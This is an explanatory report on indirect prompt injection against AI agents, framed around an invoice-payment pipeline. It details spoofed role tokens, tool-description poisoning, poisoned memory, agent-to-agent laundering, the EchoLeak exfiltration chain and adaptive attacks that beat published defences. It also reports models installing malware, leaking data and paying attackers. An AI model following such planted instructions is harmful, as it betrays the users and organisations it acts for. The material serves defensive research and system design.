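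A probe needs access to activations, so the publisher could run one on an open-weight model but would depend on the provider for a closed one. A probe also can't detect an injection that the model correctly attributes to a tool and follows anyway. The publisher would want to test the probe on ordinary supplier emails, because people write to suppliers much as they write to models.

### The same characters as different tokens

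On servers that companies run themselves, the tokenizer often does not split typed copies of markers into ordinary tokens, contrary to what this section has assumed so far. Zhan, Song and colleagues found in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (September 2026) that vLLM, a common program for running open-weight models, converts a marker typed inside a tool result into the real reserved token. They also measured how much this helps an attacker.

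They prepared each injection in two versions, one with the markers as reserved tokens and one with the markers split into ordinary tokens. Both versions decode to the same characters, so they look identical in a text log. Splitting also adds 7 to 33 tokens, which might itself change the model's behaviour. As a control, they made a third version that kept the reserved tokens but split ordinary words elsewhere until the token counts matched. Its success rate stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the first version's, so the extra tokens had almost no effect.

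These are the attack success rates on 400 InjecAgent cases in which the attacker wanted the model to take a harmful action:

| Model | Reserved tokens, matched length | Ordinary tokens, same characters | Difference in points | Role names in plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 58.2 | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 60.0 | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 58.6 | 31.1% |
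| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 8.1 | 20.4% |

When the attacker wanted to steal data, the differences for the first three models were 50.2, 65.5 and 39.3 points, and there was no significant difference for Qwen3-8B. Reserved tokens also helped the attacker on AgentDojo, where the agent has to complete the attacker's whole task. The difference there was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B.

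Qwen3-8B seems to recognise the split markers by reasoning about the text. When the researchers switched its reasoning off, the attack's success with ordinary tokens fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, and the difference widened to about 50 points. In an earlier study of the same model, splitting lowered the probability of the attacker's tool call only from 100.00% to 99.99%, so the study found no effect. Zhan and colleagues got nearly the same result with that measure, which was too close to its maximum to show much. On Llama-3.1, the same measure fell by 40 points.

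The advantage comes from the vector of numbers that a model looks up for each token. When the researchers gave Llama-3.1 the vector of a different reserved token at each marker, the attack still worked 96.1% of the time. When they used the average of the vectors for the split pieces instead, it worked 58.4% of the time. Reserved tokens probably have this effect because models are trained on conversations in which reserved markers appear only where a real message begins or ends. In three pairs of models, the instruction-tuned version responded more strongly to reserved markers than the version without that training.

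Hugging Face's tokenizers have a setting that splits typed markers, but only if the model's configuration declares them special. Many configurations don't declare the markers around tool calls and tool results. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which had 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. The setting left tool markers or similar ones intact in 33 of these configurations, which 255 of the models used. Attacks built only from tool markers were weaker, but reserved tokens still raised their success by 9.4 to 19.9 points. A company can avoid this by tokenizing untrusted text separately with all reserved tokens disabled. Doing so changed nothing in 545 harmless tool outputs.

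### Why ordinary-token imitations still work

The two 2026 papers seem to disagree about how much attacks depend on reserved tokens. Zhan and colleagues removed the reserved tokens from an attack, which eliminated most of its success on three of four model families. Edelman and colleagues never used reserved tokens, yet several leading models followed their injected text almost as often as real requests.

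The attacks differed, however. Zhan and colleagues used one fixed imitation for each model family in their main experiment, so that only the tokens changed. The October attack imitated a whole exchange, so both content and structure pointed to the user. The September paper also contains evidence that a better imitation can make up for the missing tokens. When its attacker could search more than 100 spellings of the markers, none with reserved tokens, the best one succeeded 92.2% of the time on Llama-3.1, compared with 98.0% for the undefended attack. On the other three models, the best spelling came within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the undefended attack.

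Reserved tokens therefore make a forged message more effective, but it can work without them. Their effect on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 is unknown because outsiders can send those models only text. If the publisher runs its own model, it should still fix its tokenizer settings, because that removes the easiest version of the attack.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Databases once had a similar problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name, and the database engine runs it. Wallace and colleagues compared their hierarchy to the solution to this problem. David C considers the comparison dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection has an equally complete solution.

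In a parameterised query, the database treats the payee's name only as a value. If the name contains a command, the database searches for a payee with that text as its name and finds none. This holds for every possible string, including those nobody has tested.

A properly configured tokenizer provides part of this guarantee. It can ensure that no text in an email ever becomes a reserved token, and software can check this for each message. But the model doesn't have to rely on reserved tokens when it attributes text. Edelman and colleagues proved that a network with suitable weights would always get the role right. Training adjusts a model's weights to perform well on examples, and a model can do just as well on those examples by learning a wrong rule.

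Another difference is that a payee's name never needs to change what a query does, but an invoice is supposed to affect what the acting model does. Even if the model attributed every word correctly, it would still have to judge which of the supplier's requests to act on.

David C therefore describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that someone with few privileges can trick into misusing its own privileges. A low failure rate offers less protection than it seems to, because an attacker can keep trying. If the acting model followed only 1% of forged notes and each attempt were independent, an attacker who sent 100 notes would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

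## How does a hostile instruction pass from one system to the next?

People outside the publisher can't write to the acting model directly, but anyone can email an invoice, and the publisher's software then copies part of that email into the model's context. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named this kind of attack indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. An attacker plants an instruction in something a model is likely to retrieve, such as a web page, an email or a code file, and the model follows it while working for somebody else. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction into the prompt.

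Greshake and colleagues tested indirect prompt injection on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat, code-completion tools, and applications they had built themselves. When a user opened Bing's chat beside a web page, invisible text on the page could steer the model. They compared processing untrusted text to running an untrusted program, because the text can influence which functions the model calls next.

### One request, from the email to the bank

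Suppose a fraudster emails an invoice in Calder Paper's name, and one sentence in it asks for the money to go to a new account. Two models and two ordinary programs handle the request before any money moves:

| Step | How the request gets through | How it could stop here |
|---|---|---|
| The reader model writes the record | The model copies or rewords it in `note` | The model leaves it out, since no field is meant for bank details |
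| A program checks the record against the schema | `note` accepts any string | It can't |
| The acting model reads the record | The model enters the new number as `account` | The model ignores the request or refers the invoice to a person |
| The payment tool runs the call | The tool pays whichever account the call names | The tool rejects accounts that are not on file, if someone has programmed it to |

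A 40-character limit on `note` wouldn't help much, because an account number and a few words would still fit, while a real delivery note might not. A rule against digits would remove the order number along with the account number. Fields with a narrow format are safer. The hostile instruction can't fit in `due_date` if the schema enforces a date format, or in `currency` if the schema lists the permitted codes. But deleting `note` wouldn't be enough, because `payee` is also a free string and could carry the instruction.

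Rewording can help or harm the attacker. If the reader model summarises the email in its own words, the summary will probably omit any imitation role markers, which some attacks depend on. But it will still contain the account number, and the request will now appear in the neutral prose of the publisher's own system. A note that the supplier has changed banks can look like a fact the reader model has checked, even though the model has only repeated a stranger's claim.

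The request has to get through every step, so its overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If the reader model passed on half of such requests and the acting model acted on one in ten of those, 5% of the emails would work. A third model in the chain could drop the request, but it could also make it more convincing to the next model.

### Tool results

The record is only one of the texts in the acting model's context. Every tool call adds more text, some of it from other companies.

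In early December 2026, a developer's routine queries to Alibaba Cloud began to fail after about an hour of normal use, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). Some of the queries returned 7,153 bytes of English text in JSON, addressed to the AI agent making them. The text instructed the agent to send back the computer's login name and public IP address, along with the agent's model, task and operating instructions, none of which the queries needed. The developer did not supply this information, and nobody has shown that any other user's agent did.

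Alibaba Cloud confirmed that its systems had returned such a prompt. The company described it as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would no longer use prompts as countermeasures. Some details remain uncertain because the technical checks come from one person's machine and another forum user could not reproduce the response.

The developer's connection had a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain, so checking the sender would not have revealed a problem. The publisher's bank could likewise return a genuine, well-formed result containing a request that the acting model should not follow.

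*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Nandy, 2026) reports a test of 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents. Injections through tool results succeeded in 43% of attempts, compared with 31.2% across all attacks.

### Tool descriptions

A model also reads the description of each tool it could call, so whoever writes a description can give the model instructions. *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (Song, Dai and Tao, 2026) examines attacks that hide an instruction in a description while the tool's code stays harmless. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. It can work even if the model never calls the poisoned tool, because the description is already in the model's context.

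For example, the publisher might connect a free currency converter from a public list of MCP servers. The converter's description explains how to convert an amount and then adds a supposed accounting rule about where to send payments. The converter works properly, and a review of its code would find nothing wrong. All the publisher's invoices are in pounds, so the acting model has no reason to call the converter, but the rule is still in the model's context before every payment.

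The instruction hierarchy may offer little protection against hostile instructions in tool descriptions. Song and colleagues point out that applications typically load these descriptions as privileged, system-level context. A model trained to treat instructions in tool results as untrusted may therefore still follow one in a tool's description.

### Stored memory

Many agents save notes for later tasks, and an instruction in those notes can remain after the message it came from is deleted. Suppose the acting model refers the fraudulent invoice to a person, but also saves the new account number in its notes on Calder Paper. Someone in finance recognises the fraud and deletes the email. In February a genuine invoice arrives, the model uses the account number in its notes, and the payment goes to the fraudster. An investigator who read only the February email would find nothing suspicious.

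Greshake and colleagues warned of this in 2023, when ChatGPT's plugins could already save a conversation to memory along with any documents the model had retrieved. They also pointed out that several applications might share one memory, so an instruction planted through one could reach the others.

A hostile instruction can also spread itself from agent to agent. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested such an attack on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. The attack had a 63% success rate and spread across up to five hops between agents, but only in an isolated test network. The text degraded as models reworded it, and the platform's own sandbox stopped the attack completely.

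### Messages from other agents

A model that would ignore an instruction in a file may act on another model's report about that file. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov tested this in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025), using three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. In most of their set-ups, an orchestrator model gave jobs to other agents and used their status reports to decide what to do next.

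In the basic attack, a file contained a fake error message claiming that someone had to run the file before reading it. The file-reading agent reported the error, as it would a real one. The orchestrator then told another agent to run the file, which gave the attacker control of the computer. Triedman and colleagues describe this as laundering the attacker's request, because the orchestrator receives it as the output of a trusted agent.

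A malicious web page led these systems to run harmful code 45% to 64% of the time, averaged across models. Some combinations of model and orchestrator ran it every time. Older injection methods, which did not imitate the system's own status messages, almost never worked on the same frameworks.

One agent's refusal did not always stop the attack. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the harmful program. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a comment warning against executing it, and a third agent executed it.

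In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of getting agents with access to a computer's command line to install malware. Of 18 models, 17 complied when the instruction was in the prompt, 15 when it was in a retrieved document, and all 18 when it came from another agent.

This supports the idea that models trust other agents too much, but less strongly than one might conclude from the 100% figure. Only three models resisted the instruction in the retrieved document but obeyed it when it came from an agent, and most of the 18 would install malware whichever way the instruction arrived. The models also date from July 2025. The publisher should still treat the reader model's output as no more trustworthy than the email it came from.

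Cyber Security News (2026) describes a flaw that researchers at the security company Pillar found in the code repository for Google's Agent Development Kit, which programmers use to build agents. The repository used two levels of agent. A low-privileged agent responded whenever anyone opened an issue or proposed a change to the code. A high-privileged agent had authority over the code and was supposed to work only for trusted maintainers. An outsider could use prompt injection to make the first agent invoke the second. Because many developers use the kit, a malicious change to its code could have spread into their products.

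Companies don't always agree that such behaviour is a flaw. AppOmni, another security company, found that the default settings in ServiceNow's business software could let agents discover and recruit one another, which might turn a harmless request into data theft. ServiceNow replied that the system worked as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risk, according to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*. Keeping the payment tool away from the reader model doesn't protect the publisher if that model can ask an agent that has the tool to use it.

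### Valid calls with harmful arguments

Planted text causes direct harm only when it leads a system to act. Often the action is an ordinary, valid tool call, such as a `pay_invoice` call with a fraudster's account number.

AgentDojo, the benchmark behind several of the results on role spoofing, tests for this kind of harm. It simulates office software, a bank, a travel service and a team chat. It has more than 900 combinations of a user's task with an attacker's task, according to Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr's *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). The attacker's text goes where an outsider could write, such as the body of an email. Afterwards, ordinary code checks whether the model carried out the attacker's task, such as sending an email or transferring money, so the attack doesn't count as successful if the model only promises to do it.

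Hofer and colleagues used a language model to write injections and improve them based on the target model's responses. On 80 pairs of tasks, the attack succeeded 45.2% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and about 5% of the time against GPT-5. They also report 30% success against GPT-5 with four attempts. Four attempts at 5% each could produce at most 20%, so the two figures can't come from the same set of trials, but they suggest that repeated attempts help. Injections developed on the small open-weight models did not transfer to GPT-5. An attacker would therefore want to develop injections on the model the publisher uses, which is easy if the publisher rents a commercial one.

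AgentDojo scores depend heavily on the attack, so newer models don't necessarily score better, and a single percentage means little without a description of the attack. The role-spoofing attack by Edelman and colleagues worked far more often on GPT-5.4 than Hofer and colleagues' attack did on GPT-5. On Claude Opus 5, restoring the benchmark's usual formatting was enough to stop the attack by Edelman and colleagues.

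### Data that leaves inside an argument

A call can also do what the user asked and still give away information. Suppose the payment tool had a `reference` field whose contents appeared on the supplier's bank statement. A supplier might claim on its invoice that auditors need the publisher's approval limit in that field. If the acting model complied, it would send the correct amount to the correct account, but the supplier would learn how large an invoice can be before a person checks it.

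Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, tested five configurations of DeepSeek and Claude models on a similar task. Each model had an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation in its context and prepared a product offer. A memo from an untrusted source claimed that the offer had to include these details. In 90 of the 120 sessions, the prompt also contained a privacy rule that prohibited sending them. The model still put at least one of them in the call in 40 of those 90 sessions.

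Stronger privacy rules helped some models more than others. Under the strictest rule, the two DeepSeek configurations leaked nothing, but the three Claude configurations leaked data in 8 of 18 sessions. These numbers are small. The researchers also put the rule, the memo and the customer's details into one prompt, so the models had written labels to tell them apart but no separate message roles. They captured the arguments on their own computer, so the experiment measured what models would send rather than actual theft.

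A user could easily miss such a leak, because many applications display only the model's final reply, which need not mention what was in the arguments. Permission systems usually control which tools a model may call, but not which facts from its context it may put in each field.

### Output that other software executes

OWASP calls it improper output handling when software passes a model's output to another component without checking it or making it safe for that component. This can cause harm even if no model obeys a hostile instruction.

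Suppose the publisher's accounting program builds a database query by pasting in the payee's name from the record. A supplier called O'Brien Paper would break the query, because the database would treat the apostrophe as the end of the name. A fraudster could exploit this by putting SQL commands in the name, an attack called SQL injection, and a reader model that copied the name exactly would pass the commands on. Constrained decoding would not prevent this, because an apostrophe is an ordinary character in a JSON string.

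The same mistake can happen in other programs. If a script puts the invoice number into a shell command to rename a file, certain characters in the number can start a second command. If a web page displays the note without treating it as plain text, the note can add links, images or code to the page.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, combined prompt injection with this kind of error. Copilot is an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents to answer employees' questions. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how researchers at Aim Labs built the attack. The attacker sent an employee one long email that covered many common workplace topics, so Copilot was likely to retrieve it when the employee asked an unrelated question. The email's instructions seemed to address the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so they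 got past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections.

At that point Copilot had the attacker's email and the company's private data in the same context. The email led it to write an image link with some of that data in the web address. Copilot's software removed ordinary links to outside sites but missed a less common way of writing them. The employee's browser then tried to load the image without the employee clicking on anything, which meant sending the address, and the data in it, to another server. A browser rule blocked unfamiliar sites but permitted a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, and this service passed the data to the attacker.

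The model made the attack possible by following the instructions in the email, but the data left through conventional weaknesses in the handling of links and images. GCVE (2025), a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711. Its entry rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10 and classifies the flaw as a failure to neutralise output that a downstream component uses, which closely matches OWASP's category. Ravia reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw and confirmed that it had affected no customers. But a year later Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) described another Copilot flaw that could let an attacker obtain information through command injection.

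### How common attacks are in practice

Researchers found EchoLeak and the flaws at Google and ServiceNow before any known criminal use. Alibaba Cloud did send its prompt to a customer, but says it did so for security. The best evidence on what other people are doing comes from the public web, where anyone can search for planted instructions.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses collected in October 2025. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Site operators wrote 81% of the instructions, often placing them in technical headers that browsers do not display. People who posted material such as job advertisements on someone else's site wrote another 18%.

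Khodayari and colleagues also used two other search services, which raised the total to 15,387. Most of these instructions were closer to pranks or protests than to fraud. The most common type, with 3,504 examples, was an instruction to return random numbers. About 4,000 instructions were meant to stop AI systems from using a site's content, 3,000 to expose automated visitors, and 1,500 to improve or damage a reputation. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. The rate was 0.2% to 1.1% when the page kept its structure.

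Google found a similar mixture in its own scans of the web, including pranks, attempts to promote businesses and a few crude attempts to steal data or delete files. It saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious examples rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the counts, so the increase may have been from a very small base.

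Some attackers now use hidden instructions to get money. The security company Zscaler found a fake documentation page for a Python library, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026). Hidden text on the page told coding agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error and directed the payment to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. When Zscaler tested the page on agents running 26 different models, four paid. The article does not mention any payments outside the test. By August, criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

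Attackers may also have stolen data from systems in use. Song and colleagues refer to attacks on Copilot in June 2026 that sent private calendar and mailbox data to malicious servers. They do not say whether criminals or researchers carried out the attacks.

Web scans are a poor guide to the publisher's risk because they don't include private email and they depend on known phrases. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 phrases, such as variations on a command to ignore earlier instructions. An invoice that politely announced a change of bank would contain none of them, so the search would miss it even on a public page.

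## Which defences work when a model must read untrusted output?

Calder Paper's invoices arrive by email, so the publisher's reader model has to read text from strangers. The publisher can try to stop its models from following instructions planted in that text, by training the models or filtering what they read. It can also limit what each model can do, on the assumption that an attack will eventually succeed.

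### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

Developers train a model to resist indirect prompt injection by planting instructions in the tool results of practice tasks. In preference training, each example pairs an answer that completes the user's task with one that follows the planted instruction, and the model learns to favour the first. SecAlign++ uses this kind of preference training.

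Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, found that such training can also teach a model to distrust useful guidance in tool results, which sometimes contain instructions that the agent should follow. In one example, a user asked the agent to change a password and to complete the task alone. The change needed a verification code, which the agent could get through its tools. The original model fetched the code and finished the job, but the trained model stopped and asked the user for the code. A model trained this way might also ignore Calder Paper's request to quote order 7731.

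Their own method, RAISED, starts with a frozen copy of the model. This copy invents small tasks with working tools, solves them, and then, in a separate role, writes injections for the tool results. Many of the tasks require the agent to act on a legitimate instruction from a tool. A second copy then trains on the same tasks, sometimes with the injections and sometimes without. Its target is always what the frozen copy would have written without them. At each position *i*, let *q*ᵢ be the frozen copy's probabilities for the next token and *h*′ᵢ the text so far, with or without an injection. Training minimises

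$$\sum_i D_{KL}\bigl(q_i \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid h'_i)\bigr)$$

where *p*θ gives the second copy's probabilities and *D* is the KL divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. The second copy learns to continue as if the injection were absent, and it still has the legitimate instructions to follow.

These are the results for Gemma-4-12B on AgentDojo:

| Version | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
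|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% |
| SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% |
| RAISED | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% |

The two methods differed more on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which outside content may include instructions the agent must follow. When no attack was present, SecAlign++ reduced the share of tasks completed from 61.7% to 45.6%, while RAISED reduced it only to 60.0%. RAISED also helped Qwen3.8-27B, which was already fairly robust, lowering the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 5.8% to 0.9%.

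All these attacks were set in advance and not tailored to the model under test. Dhouib and colleagues present RAISED as one layer of protection, not a substitute for sandboxes or restricted permissions.

### Filters and second opinions

A filter is usually a small classifier that checks each tool result before the main model reads it and blocks anything that looks like an attack. In Dhouib and colleagues' tests, the filter PromptGuard 2 lowered Gemma's attack success rate from 39.5% to 16.1%, but it also lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 64.0% to 42.9%. If the publisher blocks an email because one sentence looks suspicious, it also loses the invoice in that email.

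Other defences examine the agent's action instead of the text. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reruns each step after rewriting the outside text to weaken any commands in it while keeping the facts. If the agent no longer makes the same tool call, the software treats the text as the cause of the call and blocks it. In the paper's tests, this stopped every fixed attack but roughly doubled the number of tokens used.

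In *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a second model checks each tool call without seeing the raw outside text. It checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the call serves the user's goal, and whether the arguments match what the user or earlier steps established. If a call fails a check, the agent gets one chance to correct it. Attacks succeeded 0.65% of the time, and the agents completed almost as many tasks as without the defence, but the researchers tested only hand-written attacks, none optimised against the defence.

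The publisher would have trouble using either check to protect an account number. The acting model is asked to pay as the invoice specifies, so the invoice is a legitimate cause of the payment. He and colleagues exclude tasks in which the user lets untrusted content fully determine a critical argument.

### When attackers adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested defences against attackers who knew about them. For the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed attack texts, tried them on the defended model, scored the results, and used the best ones to write the next batch. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

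They tested twelve defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get harmful answers for themselves. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. These are some of the results for prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks where outside text begins and ends | Above 95% |
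| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on planted instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text with a classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the text with a classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

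Meta SecAlign had allowed only 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks to succeed. SecAlign++, from the same paper, did about as well as RAISED on fixed attacks. That is a reason to treat RAISED's 1.0% as provisional until somebody has attacked it in the same way.

The filters failed partly because many successful attacks looked like ordinary office procedure. A filter strict enough to block them would also block genuine messages. The attack on MELON exploited the second run with a condition that made the planted instruction inactive whenever the agent was only summarising.

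Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets and, in attacks on filters, showed them the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. A fraudster who emails the publisher would get much less feedback, so 96% is not a forecast of how many emails would work. But the fraudster could practise on a copy of the same commercial model, and on the same filter if it is public.

Attacks succeed less often in more recent tests, but some still succeed. Even after OpenAI's instruction-hierarchy training, GPT-5-Mini failed against about 12% of the attacks that people had adapted to it. In a test based on the methods of Nasr and colleagues, He and colleagues found that adapted attacks on Gemini 2.5 got past AttriGuard 6.6% of the time and past other defences 29.5% to 82.0% of the time. They designed both AttriGuard and the test, and they say AttriGuard offers no proof of security.

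An average success rate also doesn't show how the successes are distributed. Suppose a benchmark's 1,000 attacks succeed 1% of the time on average. Each attack might work once in a hundred attempts, or ten of them might work every time. In the second case, an attacker who finds one of the ten can send it to every company that uses the same model. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. In one test described below, an agent resisted every attack on 47 pairs of tasks, but the 95% confidence interval for its resistance ran from 92.4% to 100%.

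### Separating the planner from the reader

In 2023, Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model plans and can call tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools and can only return values. The publisher's system resembles this, except that the note field can still pass untrusted text to the model that makes payments.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a stricter Microsoft design that stores a tool result in a variable and gives the planner only a label, such as `x1`. The planner can pass `x1` to another tool without seeing its contents. If the planner needs a fact from the text, a quarantined model extracts it, and constrained decoding keeps the answer within a schema.

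This works best when the sequence of actions does not depend on the data. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data independent, and an example is forwarding an invoice to the finance department, which a planner can do without reading the invoice. They call a task data dependent when the planner must read the data to choose its actions, as when it carries out every task on a to-do list. Whoever can edit the list can then influence the agent's actions.

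### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, combines this division with information-flow control, which tracks where each value came from and limits what it can influence. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose somebody at the publisher asks the system to pay the invoice that Calder Paper sent today.

The privileged model reads only this request and the tool definitions. It writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python:

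```python
email = find_email(sender="Calder Paper", date="today")
invoice = ask_reader("Find the total and due date.", email, Invoice)
pay_invoice("Calder Paper", invoice.amount, "GBP", invoice.due_date)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the plan. It fetches the email and labels it with its source and the people who may read it. At the second line, the interpreter sends the email to the quarantined model, which returns an amount and a date. These values inherit the email's labels. "Calder Paper" and "GBP" are part of the plan, so they count as trusted.

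Before the interpreter runs `pay_invoice`, it calls a policy function written by the developer. This function receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and either allows or blocks the call.

If the email contains a request for payment to a new account, the quarantined model may follow it, but it can only return an amount and a date. The plan already exists and contains no account number. The attacker can still change the amount because `invoice.amount` comes from the email, so CaMeL needs the policy as well as the separation between the models.

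The policy determines whether the system is useful. In one example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a money transfer may go ahead only if neither the recipient nor the amount depends on untrusted data. Under that rule, the publisher could never pay an invoice automatically, because the amount always comes from a supplier. The developer would have to write a looser policy, such as one that accepts an amount matching the publisher's own purchase order.

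CaMeL applies its policy to each call as the plan runs, so it may find a problem only after doing most of the work. CaMeLoT checks the plan before it runs. It converts the program into a diagram of its possible steps, then uses a model checker, a program that searches every path through the diagram for a violation. It can therefore enforce rules about order, such as requiring a delivery check before any payment. If a path breaks a rule, the software describes that path to the planner, which can repair the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

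### Labels that can leak

A guarantee based on labels holds only if the software never loses a label. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found ways that CaMeL can lose them. Suppose a program sets a public variable to true and changes it to false only if a secret balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret. But anyone who sees that the variable is still true learns that the balance is high. CaMeL also runs its retry loop outside the part of the system that tracks labels, so a program can use the loop to leak one bit (one yes-or-no answer) per attempt until it has revealed the whole secret.

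Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language in which every value has a label that every operation updates. They gave a computer-checked proof that secret values cannot affect public results, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The proof covers programs that a model writes while the system is running. It also covers the interpreter that calls the model, so labels cannot be lost in a separate, unchecked implementation.

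Sometimes a program has to trust a value from an untrusted source. LLMbda has an explicit command for this, called endorsement, which reviewers can search for. The planner decides what to endorse before any outside text can influence it. The proof that secrets are protected still holds when a program endorses a value, but it can't show that the value is true.

### Values that remain untrusted for months

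Labels also help with stored memory. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives an example much like the publisher's. An agent saves the details of an invoice on Monday, including an attacker's account number, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay the invoice.

SPA's planner writes one complete plan per request, and ordinary software checks all of it before any tool runs. Saved values keep their labels, and later planners see only descriptions of them. Each label has a level of confidentiality, *C*, and a level of trust, *I*. A value *s* may flow to a destination *d* only if

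$$C(s) \le C(d) \quad \text{and} \quad I(s) \ge I(d)$$

A value can be sent to a destination only if the destination is allowed to receive data of that confidentiality and the value is at least as trusted as the destination requires. A value computed from several others takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest trust among them. A summary of an untrusted email is therefore untrusted too, however neutral its wording. If the publisher's payment tool required a trusted account number, a number saved from a fraudulent email in January would still fail the check in February.

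### Isolation without a fixed plan

AgentSys, by Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), keeps more of an ordinary agent's flexibility. The main agent chooses one step at a time. Before each tool runs, the agent specifies which fields it should get back and their types. A temporary worker model reads the raw result and returns only those fields as JSON. If the worker tries to call a tool that changes something, another model checks the call against the user's request.

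The isolation in AgentSys keeps long injections out of the main agent's context, where the agent would reread them at every step. With no defence, injections in tasks of four tool calls succeeded 60.5% of the time if they arrived in the first round and 15.4% if they arrived in the second. The isolation is weaker than in CaMeL, however, because the main agent reads the returned values. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a string field can still contain an attacker's text. The main agent also accepts any reply that parses as JSON, even if the worker departs from the requested list of fields.

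### Security and completed tasks

The table shows the benefits and drawbacks of these designs. The first three rows are from tests by Wen and colleagues with GPT-4o-mini, and the next two from tests by Girrens and Wang with GPT-5.4-nano. Both teams used all four parts of AgentDojo. The last three rows are from tests by Garby and colleagues with GPT-5.2 on the banking part only. Randori is the agent they wrote in LLMbda.

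| Design | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.5% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 33.4% | 0% |
| AgentSys | 64.4% | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| SPA without label checks | 53.0% | 54.7% | 0.4% |
| SPA with label checks | 29.0% | 29.5% | 0% |
| CaMeL without policies | 66.7% | 71.1% | 0.4% |
| CaMeL with policies | 37.5% | 30.0% | 0% |
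| Randori | 75.0% | 65.0% | 0.5% |

Comparisons between the three groups are unreliable because the models, tasks and attacks differ. In the last group, the banking suite has only 16 user tasks, so the gap between Randori and CaMeL without policies could be due to chance. The table also omits the CaMeL runs under attack that failed to finish.

Writing the plan before reading any data stopped nearly all the attacks, even with the label checks off. The reason, according to Garby and colleagues, is that in 97 of the 144 pairs of tasks in the banking suite, the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. Adding strict checks stopped the last few successful attacks but cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half. About 53% of SPA's runs with label checks ended because the checker rejected the plan, typically for passing an untrusted tool result to a tool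 that required trusted input.

The benchmark probably understates the value of those checks, because most of its attacks try to make the agent do something new, which a fixed plan already prevents. A fraudster who wants to alter the amount of a payment the publisher already intends to make doesn't need to change the plan. The results also provide little evidence about stored attacks. Girrens and Wang built a version of AgentDojo with several requests per session, but they note that its attack was not designed to wait for a later request.

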